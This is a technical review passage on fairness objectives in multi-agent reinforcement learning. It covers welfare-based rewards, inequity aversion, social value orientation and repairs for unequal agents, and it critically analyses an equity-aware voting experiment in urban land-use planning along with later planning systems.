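Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and the best action depends only on the current state. A welfare function applied to final returns cannot be split into separate steps this way. Suppose two agents take turns receiving a reward of 1. Their returns are equal after two steps, but Nash welfare, the product of their rewards, is 0 at each step. Applying it at every step would therefore give this fair arrangement the lowest possible score.

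The right action can also depend on past rewards. In an example from Siddique and colleagues' study, two users have received 10 and 0 so far. One action would now give them 0 and 10, and the other would give each 5. The welfare function puts a weight of 0.8 on the lower return and 0.2 on the higher. If only future rewards count, the first action scores 2 and the second scores 5. If past rewards count too, the final returns are (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first action is better. An agent that does not know the past rewards cannot make this choice reliably.

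The remedy is to add the returns so far to the state and pay out the change in welfare at each step:

r̃ = W(R + r) − W(R)

R is the list of returns so far and r is the list of new rewards. When the agent adds up these welfare-based rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the final welfare minus the initial welfare. Standard algorithms can then maximise this difference. In the example, the first action gives a reward of 10 − 2 = 8 and the second gives 7 − 2 = 5.

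Siddique and colleagues use this construction in their work on adjusting trained policies. But their theorem shows that it maximises expected welfare, the objective they had argued against. In the coin-toss example, it would choose the sure 4. The construction also makes the state larger, and in a decentralised team, every agent would need to know what the others have received.

The weighted advantages described earlier avoid the problem for the welfare of expected returns. During each update, the weights depend only on expected returns from the start of the episode, so the weighted rewards still add up in the usual way. However, the weights change as the agents improve, which changes the objective for each update.

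### A sound objective can still produce a poor policy

Even when the best outcome involves no levelling down, agents may still fail to find it. In one test from their work on adjusting policies, Siddique and colleagues had a single agent gather four crops, each treated as a separate recipient. They trained three common algorithms on the total reward and then on a generalised Gini function. The table gives the average total reward and the reward from the least-gathered crop.

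| Algorithm | Total, trained on the sum | Lowest crop | Total, trained on generalised Gini | Lowest crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 619 | 0.05 |

With the welfare objective, only PPO learned to gather all four crops, and its total fell by 31%. The other two algorithms each left at least one crop almost untouched. Siddique and colleagues also left the policies trained on the sum unchanged and used a second network to shift their action probabilities towards higher welfare. This raised the total for all three algorithms, but the reward from the least-gathered crop never exceeded 0.22.

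## What happens when each agent is made to dislike inequality?

A designer can keep the agents as separate learners and add a penalty for inequality to each one's own reward, rather than give the whole group one reward with an equity term. The penalty can apply when an agent has less than the others, when it has more, or in both cases. This can lead self-interested learners to cooperate, but the two kinds of penalty have very different effects, and both can backfire when some agents can earn more than others.

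### Separate weights for being behind and being ahead

The usual formula is inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 as a model of human behaviour. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, agent i receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

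Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, α is the weight on being behind, and β is the weight on being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two penalties envy and guilt, though these are only labels for terms in a formula.

Either penalty can cause levelling down. In outcome B = (4, 3, 3), the second and third agents are each 1 behind the first and level with each other, so each receives 3 − α/2. In C = (2, 2, 2), each receives 2. If α is above 2, these two agents rank C above B, although both have more in B. If β is above 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone gains by throwing away some of its own reward.

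In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times, so comparing them step by step would make an agent look rich just because it has picked an apple at that moment. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade over time:

eᵢᵗ = γλ eᵢᵗ⁻¹ + rᵢᵗ

The discount factor γ and a second constant, λ, set how fast old rewards fade. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple counts half as much after six steps and a tenth as much after 20.

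The smoothing also changes the effect of the weights. An agent that is ahead of everyone is penalized for an extra apple at every step until the apple fades from its total. With these constants, the penalties add up to about 9β, so they exceed the apple's reward once β is above roughly 0.11. A weight that would have only a mild effect in a one-shot game can therefore stop agents from eating.

### Envy and guilt in the prisoner's dilemma

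In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, both agents receive the same reward when they both cooperate or both defect, so there is no inequality penalty in either case. When only one agent defects, its reward is 3 higher than the other's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1 − 3α, 4 − 3β |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4 − 3β, 1 − 3α | 2, 2 |

Against a cooperator, defecting gives 4 − 3β and cooperating gives 3, so an agent has no incentive to defect when β is at least 1/3. Against a defector, defecting gives 2 and cooperating gives at most 1, so mutual defection stays stable for any weights. Reward exchange, by contrast, can make cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does.

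Envy makes it riskier to cooperate. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the exploited agent's payoff in general form as (1 + α)S − αT, where S is its original payoff and T is the defector's. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better here only when

p > (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β)

With β = 1/2 and no envy, an agent needs to be more than 2/3 sure that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself, and adding envy with α = 1 raises that threshold to 8/9. Envy can support cooperation only when the agents can also take another action, such as punishing whoever is ahead.

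### What each penalty did in training

Hughes and colleagues tested both penalties with five agents in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, and in Harvest, where overpicking destroys the apple supply. In both games, an agent could fine another, which lowered its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to cooperate in either game.

With guilt, two of the five agents in Clean Up consistently cleaned the river, and the group's return was much higher. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. But most of the group needed the guilt term, since free riders could easily exploit the agents that had it. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more rewarding.

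The results were reversed in Harvest. Guilt helped only a little, while envy greatly improved sustainability, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for overpicking.

An agent that dislikes inequality can reduce its own loss by fining the leader. Suppose one agent has a smoothed reward of 20 and the other four have 10 each. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, each of the four loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 at that step for being behind. If one of them fines the leader, it loses 1 and falls slightly behind the other three, but its total loss for the step drops to about 5.2. The leader loses the equivalent of 50 apples. In the experiments, fines cancelled out a large part of what the group gained from better harvesting.

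When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The penalties therefore work partly by giving agents immediate feedback on actions whose harm to the group appears only much later.

A simpler game showed levelling down directly. Two players collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The player in the room with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other player's uncollected apples. Pressing it brought that player no apples, so self-interested agents didn't press it, but agents with the envy term did.

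Researchers usually choose the weights by trial and error. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead estimated a guilt weight from the happiness ratings of 40 people who chose between safe payoffs and lotteries, sometimes on behalf of a partner. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the human data are compatible with almost any weight, including zero. Mehta and Shah then trained two agents on a similar task, with a penalty whenever a risky choice left the partner with less than the lottery's average payoff. The agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the human rate of 48%. The gap between their returns was 1.55, compared with 2.55 for selfish agents, but their total return was also lower, at 18.4 compared with 22.7.

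### Aiming for a ratio instead of a small gap

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward with a target angle:

θᵢ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θᵢ|

Here r̄₋ᵢ is the other agents' average reward, θ* is the target and w is a weight. The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° when it gets nothing. In A = (9, 2, 1), the first agent's angle is about 9° and the third's is about 80°. The angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's reward and the others' average, so (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) both meet a target of 45°. The agent's own reward, rᵢ, is the only part of the formula that favours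 (20, 20, 20).

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means that all agents received the same return.

| Target angles | Harvest, total return | Harvest, equality | Clean Up, total return | Clean Up, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
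| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that all aimed for equal rewards did little better than selfish ones, and in Clean Up they earned almost nothing. Populations with a target of 90° earned far more in total but divided it unequally. Most of their agents worked for others' benefit, while a few specialised in collecting the apples.

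McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations do better when equality counts as well as the total. The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker than it appears from the last row, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. When the average target was 45° in both kinds of population, the mixed ones did only slightly better. They also tuned the weight w on agents with a target of 90°, so it may not have suited agents with other targets.

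### When the agents are not equals

Both formulas treat a difference in rewards as a sign that an agent is behaving selfishly. This is reasonable when the agents are identical. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that differ. Its example is two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each prisoner's payoff is the negative of the number of years in prison.

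| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Agent 2, the one with the conviction, is behind in all four cases, even when it exploits agent 1. If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gains a year by defecting and also narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so envy adds 3α to its incentive to defect. Because agent 1 is always ahead, a guilt weight above 1/3 makes it cooperate whatever agent 2 does. The only stable outcome is then that agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects.

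Demir and colleagues looked for similar effects in two larger games. Their version of Harvest had ten agents, which could "zap" one another out of the game for 25 steps. The other was a two-agent coin game like the one described earlier. They made the agents unequal in two ways:

- **Unequal rewards.** Low-reward agents earned 0.5 per item and high-reward agents earned 1.5. In the coin game, taking a high-reward agent's coin cost that agent 3, while taking a low-reward agent's coin cost it 1.
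- **Unequal abilities.** In Harvest, half the agents had a wider zapping beam. In the coin game, one agent was "spawn-biased", which meant that whenever it took the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps.

When rewards in Harvest were unequal, inequity aversion made the low-reward agents stop moving because they incurred large penalties for falling behind the high-reward agents. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples, and their sustainability score was high because half the group had stopped competing with them.

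Social value orientation with a 45° target gave higher returns, but it encouraged a different kind of harm. High-reward and low-reward agents zapped about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards.

The effects were less obvious when agents had unequal abilities. In the coin game, the spawn-biased agent earned less than its opponent when both behaved selfishly, because each time it took one of the opponent's coins, the board filled with coins of its own colour, which the opponent then took. In Harvest, inequity aversion improved on selfish learning overall but widened the gap in returns between agents with wide and standard beams.

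### Comparing each agent with its own range

Demir and colleagues propose three repairs. The first places each agent's smoothed reward within the range it has experienced so far:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

In the example of the two prisoners, rescaling changes each agent's four payoffs to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An exploiter then gets 1 and its victim gets 0, whichever of them has the conviction. Rescaling also prevents negative rewards from giving a generous agent and a selfish one the same angle. Without rescaling, for example, the angle is −45° both when an agent earns 1 while the others average −1 and when it earns −1 while they average 1.

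The rescaling applies to the comparison but not to the agent's own reward, so the penalty shrinks relative to the gain from defecting. Agent 1 would now need a guilt weight of at least 1, instead of 1/3, to avoid defecting against a cooperator.

The second repair multiplies the weights by a separate number for each type of agent, so agents with more influence on the environment face stronger penalties. With inequity aversion in the coin game, the multiplier was 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward one. Demir and colleagues set these numbers by hand and suggest that future agents could learn them.

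The third repair limits what each agent needs to know. An agent observes the smoothed rewards of the agents it can see. For each agent it can't see, it copies the most recent reward estimate held by any agent in view, so estimates spread through the group as agents come into view of one another.

With all three repairs, both types of agent in the unequal-reward version of Harvest harvested, and the high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game. In the coin game with unequal rewards, the repaired inequity aversion led both agents to collect only their own coins. When abilities were unequal, cooperation also emerged faster, and the gap between wide-beam and standard agents in Harvest disappeared.

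These experiments tested the repairs together, so they don't show how much each one contributed. The repaired methods also had extra weights to tune for each type of agent, which may explain some of their advantage.

A deeper problem is that the first repair treats an agent's best result so far as the best it could achieve. Suppose the others keep one agent away from the apples, so its smoothed reward never exceeds 2, while theirs reach 10. When it has 1 and they have 5, every agent is halfway up its own range and the formula measures no inequality. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges stabilized quickly during training, but a low, stable range can result from exclusion as well as low ability.

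### Judging others without seeing their rewards

Even with local information, agents must report their rewards to one another, which cars from competing manufacturers might not do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids this by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply the same model to the other agents' observations and actions. If an agent earns 1 for eating an apple, it predicts that another agent also earns 1 for eating an apple. During training, each agent still receives all the others' observations and actions.

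The predicted rewards can replace the true ones in the inequity-aversion formula. An optional look-ahead term adds the reward the agent would expect to receive from the other's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems worse off, even if apples are about to grow for it.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested a simpler preference, which rewards an agent when the others' average outcome rises, whether or not the outcomes are equal. With this preference, they could leave the reward unchanged and instead use the predictions in the policy update, so that actions gain credit when the other agents do better than expected. The table gives results for five agents in Clean Up, averaged over eight runs.

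| Method | Total return | Lowest agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, predicted rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Concern for others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Concern for others' average, predictions in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |

The highest total came from a group that had split into cleaners and eaters, and its poorest agent got nothing. Inequity aversion with predicted rewards produced a total 12% lower, but each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and the agents shared the cleaning fairly evenly.

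Surprisingly, predicted rewards worked better than true ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem much better off than one that is cleaning. With true rewards, agents with a strong guilt weight stopped eating, so tuning selected a weak one. This fits the earlier calculation that even a small β could make an apple not worth eating.

The comparison is confounded, however, because only the version with predicted rewards had the look-ahead. With three agents, true rewards gave a higher total than predicted rewards (820 against 664), but with seven agents they gave a lower one (345 against 1,006). The look-ahead doesn't explain the result for seven agents, since predicted rewards without it produced 1,069.

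Inequity aversion performed poorly in Commons Harvest. With true rewards, the total return of seven agents averaged −1,935, though results varied enormously between runs. Only fines could make the total negative. The version with predicted rewards, look-ahead and a weaker envy weight averaged 271, compared with 211 for selfish agents. But agents whose own rewards were rescaled, with no information about the others, averaged 302, so the small gain over selfish agents is not good evidence that the comparison with others helped.

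The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only a small part of the map. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents using predicted rewards earned nothing, although the predictions were still accurate. Removing the look-ahead raised their total reward to 111. When agents used true rewards, adding the look-ahead cut the total from 573 to zero. Each agent had learned the value of positions from its own limited view, so it misjudged the prospects of agents elsewhere.

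In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much, whether the agents used true or predicted rewards. Self-reference can't detect this difference, but agents using true rewards didn't act on it either.

Some unfairness appears only over many episodes. In the game Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The highest possible total is 17, and in successful groups the same three agents usually held the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced its reward for further gains if it had been ahead. All the agents then took turns leaving, and the worst-off gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The total fell to 13.08, largely because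 the agents had no way to agree on who should hold the lever, so the wrong number often tried.

### Adding concern for the other agent's total

Inequity aversion penalises gaps but gives an agent no direct reason to want the others to prosper. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two concerns. For two agents with positive returns, each one maximises

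u = (a Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a) Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures selfishness, and ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum that ignores inequality, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. With equal weights, the formula ranks outcomes the same way as alpha-fairness with α = 1 − ρ.

For Clean Up, the paper uses a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so the other agent's return has more than twice the weight of the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, these values make cooperating with a cooperator worth 3, compared with 1.58 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.74, compared with 2 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore the best choice whatever the other agent does, which inequity aversion could not achieve.

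The method also applies the formula to future returns instead of past rewards. When an agent cleans the river, the apples that both agents later collect count towards the value of cleaning.

In a difficult version of Clean Up, the cleaning tool failed half the time. The table gives the results from ten runs with two agents.

| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality |
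|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Team average | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The advantage was smaller when the cleaning tool always worked. Both agents then cleaned in six of the ten runs, compared with three with inequity aversion.

Further tests examined altruism and concern for fairness separately. More altruism made the agents clean more in total, but extreme altruism made both the work and the rewards very unequal. More concern for fairness spread the work and rewards more evenly without increasing the amount of cleaning.

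In Harvest, two agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for a team reward, 0.49 for self-interest and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so these results are much less reliable than those for Clean Up. Equality was at least 0.88 for every method, and the gain came mainly from altruism, which stopped the agents from exhausting the apples. Like a team reward, the combined preference still faces the credit assignment problem.

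## How did an equity-aware reward compare with greedy voting in a city-planning experiment?

A designer can combine self-interest, a global objective and an equity term in one reward. An early example, *AI Agent as Urban Planner* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2023), used such a reward to train five agents to vote on land use in Kendall Square, a district of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trained agents scored best on both the planning targets and equity. But greedy voters, which had no training or equity term, came within 1.6% of them on equity, and the experiment does not show whether the equity term caused even that difference.

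### The district and the voters

The data divide Kendall Square into 749 parcels, each with a current land use, an area and coordinates. Qian and colleagues linked each parcel to its four nearest neighbours to form a network. The agents could change the use of open plots, vacant properties and parcels with obsolete facilities, such as factories and parking buildings. The paper does not give the number of parcels in these categories.

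The five agents represent planners, developers, and low-, middle- and high-income residents. For each parcel, every agent votes for one of five uses: residential, office, green space, commercial or facilities. The vote determines the parcel's new use, but Qian and colleagues do not say how they count votes or break ties.

Each agent has a network that chooses its votes and a critic that evaluates them. The planner and developer take the whole district into account. The residents' critics cover only what is within a 15-minute walk (about 1,250 metres).

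### Four parts of one reward

The reward is a weighted sum:

r = β₁r_I + β₂r_L + β₃r_G + β₄r_E

The first part, r_I, is the agent's own preference. Each agent has a fixed score for every land use: 0 for no expected benefit, 0.5 for a moderate benefit and 1 for the highest.

The local part, r_L, reduces the reward for winning the same request repeatedly. According to the text, the reward for a use halves each time, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The printed formula instead multiplies r_I by the number of times the preference has come up, which would make the reward grow.

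The global part, r_G, is the sum of density and diversity. Density is the number of parcels with a required land use, such as housing, relative to the district's area. Diversity is the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is each land use's share of the total. It is 0 when the whole district has one use and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 when all five uses are equally common.

The equity part, r_E, is an inequality penalty on accepted votes:

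r_E = −[std(n_low, n_mid, n_high) + |n_professionals − n_residents|]

Here n is the number of times an agent or group has got the land use it voted for. Suppose the low-, middle- and high-income agents have won 2, 6 and 4 votes, and the planner and developer have won 9 between them. The standard deviation of the residents' wins is 1.63 and the gap between the two groups' totals is |9 − 12| = 3, so r_E = −(1.63 + 3) = −4.63.

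Qian and colleagues do not say whether the second term compares group totals, as in this example, or averages. The difference matters because there are three residents and two professionals, so with totals, a unanimous vote adds 1 to the gap. On a single parcel, the penalty would be 1 for a choice that all five agents wanted but 0.47 for one that only one resident and one professional wanted.

### Six methods and their results

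Qian and colleagues compared two settings. In top-down planning, the planner decides alone, and in participatory planning all five agents vote. They tested three methods in each:

- **Random.** The planner or the voters choose land uses at random.
- **Greedy.** The planner or each voter chooses whatever benefits it most, regardless of the effect on the district.
- **Learned.** Reinforcement learning trains either a single planner or the five voters. The trained voters use the four-part reward.

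The table combines the paper's two sets of results. The inequality column is the paper's "equity reward", but lower values are better, so it appears to be r_E without the minus sign. Sustainability measures the density of green and commercial space.

| Method | Global score | Inequality | Sustainability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing land use | – | – | 0.112 | 0.416 |
| Random planner | 0.958 | 36,084 | 0.191 | 0.401 |
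| Random voting | 0.942 | 38,697 | 0.155 | 0.406 |
| Greedy planner | 0.965 | 42,117 | 0.170 | 0.404 |
| Greedy voting | 0.962 | 35,328 | 0.168 | 0.404 |
| Learned planner | 1.018 | 40,532 | 0.112 | 0.419 |
| Equity-aware voting | 1.019 | 34,775 | 0.299 | 0.449 |

Equity-aware voting had about 1.6% less inequality than greedy voting and a global score about 6% higher. It had 14% less inequality than the learned planner and almost the same global score.

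Most of the reduction in inequality came from replacing the greedy planner with greedy voters, which required no training and lowered measured inequality from 42,117 to 35,328. Equity-aware voting lowered it by only another 553. Voting does not always reduce inequality, however, since random voting produced more of it than a random planner did.

The equity-aware voters turned the core of the district into a continuous green space and put commercial uses on vacant land in the north. Sustainability rose by 167% from its existing level and diversity by 8%. The learned planner's global score was only 0.001 lower than theirs, even though its plan was very different and left sustainability at its starting level of 0.112.

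### Why greedy voting can look fair

The agents' fixed preferences help explain why the greedy voters did so well. The first five columns below are from the published preference matrix. The other two columns and the calculations that follow are not in the paper.

| Land use | Planner | Developer | Low income | Middle income | High income | Total | Agents for whom it is a top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
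| Residential | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Green space | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Commercial | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Facilities | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Green space has the highest total and is a top choice of four of the five agents. If those four vote for it, it wins four to one, and the fifth agent still gets 0.5. Green space would also score highest under a team reward based on these preferences. Greedy voters can reach a widely acceptable outcome here because their interests overlap.

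But this result depends on how the agents break ties among their top choices. Every agent has at least two, and the developer values all five uses equally. Residential use is also a top choice of four agents, but it gives the low-income agent nothing. If each agent voted for the first of its top choices in the order of the table, residential use would win every parcel by four votes to one. The experiment probably didn't use this rule, because the greedy planner would then have made the same plan as the greedy voters, but their global scores differ slightly.

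Suppose instead that each agent picks at random among its top choices, the use with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. There are 120 equally likely combinations of votes. Green space wins 38% of the time, residential use 37%, office use 18%, and the other two uses a combined 7%. The next table gives each agent's average benefit per parcel, ignoring the local part of the reward.

| Way of choosing | Planner | Developer | Low income | Middle income | High income | Total |
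|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random land use | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Greedy voting | 0.97 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 4.03 |
| Green space everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Residential everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

Greedy voting leaves no agent worse off on average than a random choice of land use. Its minimum is also higher than the greedy planner's, 0.57 against 0.50. Under these assumptions, though, its total is far below the best, because it chooses green space on only 38% of parcels. This is consistent with its reported sustainability score of 0.168, which is between those of the two random methods, so the voters probably did not turn most of the available land green.

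The matrix also shows a weakness in the equity term, which counts accepted votes rather than benefits. If green space wins every parcel four votes to one, the low- and middle-income agents always win and the high-income agent always loses, so the penalty is 0.47 per parcel. If residential use always wins four to one, the penalty is the same because the low-income agent is the only resident who loses. But the high-income agent still gets 0.5 from green space, while the low-income agent gets nothing from residential use.

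Alternating between these two uses halves the penalty to 0.24 per parcel, because the low- and high-income agents then win equally often. Compared with green space everywhere, the low-income agent's average benefit falls from 1 to 0.5, and the high-income agent's rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The group's total falls from 4.5 to 4.25, and the minimum stays at 0.5. The equity term would reward this change even though the low-income agent loses more than the high-income agent gains.

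A measure of actual benefits would avoid this problem but could still cause levelling down. Facilities give each of the three residents 0.5, whereas green space gives them 1, 1 and 0.5. Minimising the standard deviation of residents' benefits would favour facilities, although no agent prefers them to green space.

### Why the equity term's effect is unclear

The equity-aware voters differed from the greedy voters in more than the equity term. They were also trained, with a local reward and a reward for meeting planning targets. The targets probably explain much of their higher global score, since the learned planner did almost as well when no residents voted.

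The paper also omits the weights β₁ to β₄, which matter because the global scores are close to 1 and the inequality figures are in the tens of thousands, an extreme case of the scale problem described earlier. If the training reward used these values with equal weights, the improvement of 553 in inequality would count almost 10,000 times as much as the improvement of 0.057 in the global score.

The inequality figures are hard to interpret. If the agents voted once on each of the 749 parcels, the largest possible penalty would be 2,247, with all three residents winning every vote and the professionals winning none. The reported figures are at least 15 times that. Qian and colleagues may have added up the penalty over many steps or episodes, or used different units, but they do not explain the calculation.

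The paper reports no spread across runs either, so it is unclear how much the scores would change in a repeat of the experiment. The random methods offer a rough guide, because a random planner and random voters should produce similar plans on average, as long as the voting rule favours no land use. Their global scores differ by 0.016, so the 0.057 gain over greedy voting is probably more than chance. But their inequality figures differ by 2,613, nearly five times the gap between greedy and equity-aware voting. Some of that 2,613 may come from how the measure counts accepted votes when only the planner decides.

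Qian and colleagues did not test a version of the reward with only the equity term removed. To isolate that term's effect, researchers would need to train one group of voters with the published reward and another with β₄ = 0, keeping the parcels, networks, voting rule, other weights and amount of training the same. They would also need to repeat the comparison from several random starting points.

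That comparison could show an effect larger than 1.6% if the equity term offset inequality caused by training on planning targets. The learned planner's score of 40,532 suggests that such training may make outcomes less equal. The comparison could also show no effect if voting or another part of the reward was enough to keep inequality low. Adding a group that learned only from its own preferences would separate the effect of learning to vote from the effect of the shared rewards.

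Researchers could then vary β₄ to see how much the global score falls as equity improves. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) measures this trade-off in a different allocation problem. It repeats a simulation for 38 demographic features, varying the fairness weight for each, to show how total efficiency changes with the Gini index.

### Later planning systems

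Several later land-use systems include more than one stakeholder, but none provides the missing comparison. One is in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* by Gao (2025), who also co-wrote the Kendall Square study. It presents planning as a board game in which agents spend money and reputation on buildings. On the smaller boards, an altruistic agent gives a weight of 0.2 to its own resources and 0.8 to shared scores for the map. A balanced agent weights the two equally, and an interest-driven agent reverses the altruist's weights.

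Gao also tested four agents on a map of Tatsumi, a flood-prone district of Tokyo. Over 10,000 simulated games, the trained agents averaged 452.1 points (standard deviation 3.2), compared with 357.3 (standard deviation 16.0) for random play. The trained agents improved flood resistance and greenery but lowered vitality and density. Only three training runs used this map, so the spread across games does not measure how much results vary between training runs. The reward has no equity term, and the comparison with random play does not measure how gains were distributed among the stakeholders.

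Returns in Gao's game tended to be higher with more emphasis on self-interest. Gao suggests that personal and shared rewards may sometimes align, or that the game may not create enough competition. The Kendall Square preferences are limited as a test of fairness in the same way, because a group with few conflicts can do well under greedy voting. *Mediators* (Gao, 2025) also describes a physical version of the planning game, with a table where people can play alongside the agents.

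Pelcner, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi Objective Quantile Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning*, trained policymaking agents and local investors on land-cover data from the south-west of the United Kingdom. All agents shared one team reward. The tests varied the weights on three aims: keeping development away from bogs, mountains and heaths, preserving woodland and farmland, and building near existing urban areas.

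Giving one aim more weight did not always improve its score. Building near urban areas scored 0.90 when the three aims had equal weights and 0.85 when it had half the total weight. Pelcner and colleagues report standard errors, but they do not include an equity term or measure how evenly the stakeholders benefit. Changing the weights shows the effect of prioritizing one stakeholder's aim, but not whether the group should accept a lower total for a more even result.

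*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes equity in its reward, weighted equally with service, ecology, economy and satisfaction. The system combines reinforcement learning with a language model that recommends land uses. Other language-model agents play the roles of residents, developers and government and rate the plans.

The equity score compares residential areas by their distance from the nearest school and, separately, from the nearest hospital. Each score is e^(−d/800), where d is the difference in metres between the longest and shortest distances. If one area is 200 metres from a school and another is 1,000 metres away, the score is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. If both are 1,000 metres away, it rises to 1. The equity score can therefore increase when one area loses access and no area gains it, although the service score partly counteracts this by rewarding facilities within 500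 metres.

*Intelli-Planner* had the highest total score in all three communities, but another method always had a higher equity score.

| Community | Equity, *Intelli-Planner* | Highest equity | Method with the highest equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.451 | 0.531 | Simulated annealing, a search method |
| Chicago | 0.689 | 0.738 | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Madrid | 0.592 | 0.815 | Language-model planner |

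Yong and colleagues also tested the system without the language model and without reinforcement learning, but never without the equity reward. They report averages of five tests, with no measure of spread.

Other researchers have replaced trained voters with language models that discuss a plan. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes several such systems. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the earliest, which simulated a planner and 1,000 residents for each of two districts in Beijing. Residents discussed the planner's proposal in small groups, and the planner then revised it.

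The inclusion score measures the share of facilities needed by marginalised groups, such as elderly people living alone, that are within 500 metres of home. The system scored 8% higher than the best comparison method in one district and 12% higher in the other. Removing the discussion lowered inclusion and general satisfaction by 4.1% to 6.3%, and removing the residents' individual profiles lowered them by 4.7% to 8.0%. These tests show the value of consulting different residents, but they don't measure the effect of an equity reward, because the system doesn't have one.

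Gao, Xu and Dao (2024), in *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning*, also set their simulation in Kendall Square, with eight language-model agents as stakeholders. The agents discussed whether a 14-acre site should have low-income housing or a shopping mall, then scored each proposal from 0 to 10. They varied the agents' profiles and whether the agents could communicate, and ran the simulation three times. Their simulation also had no equity term.

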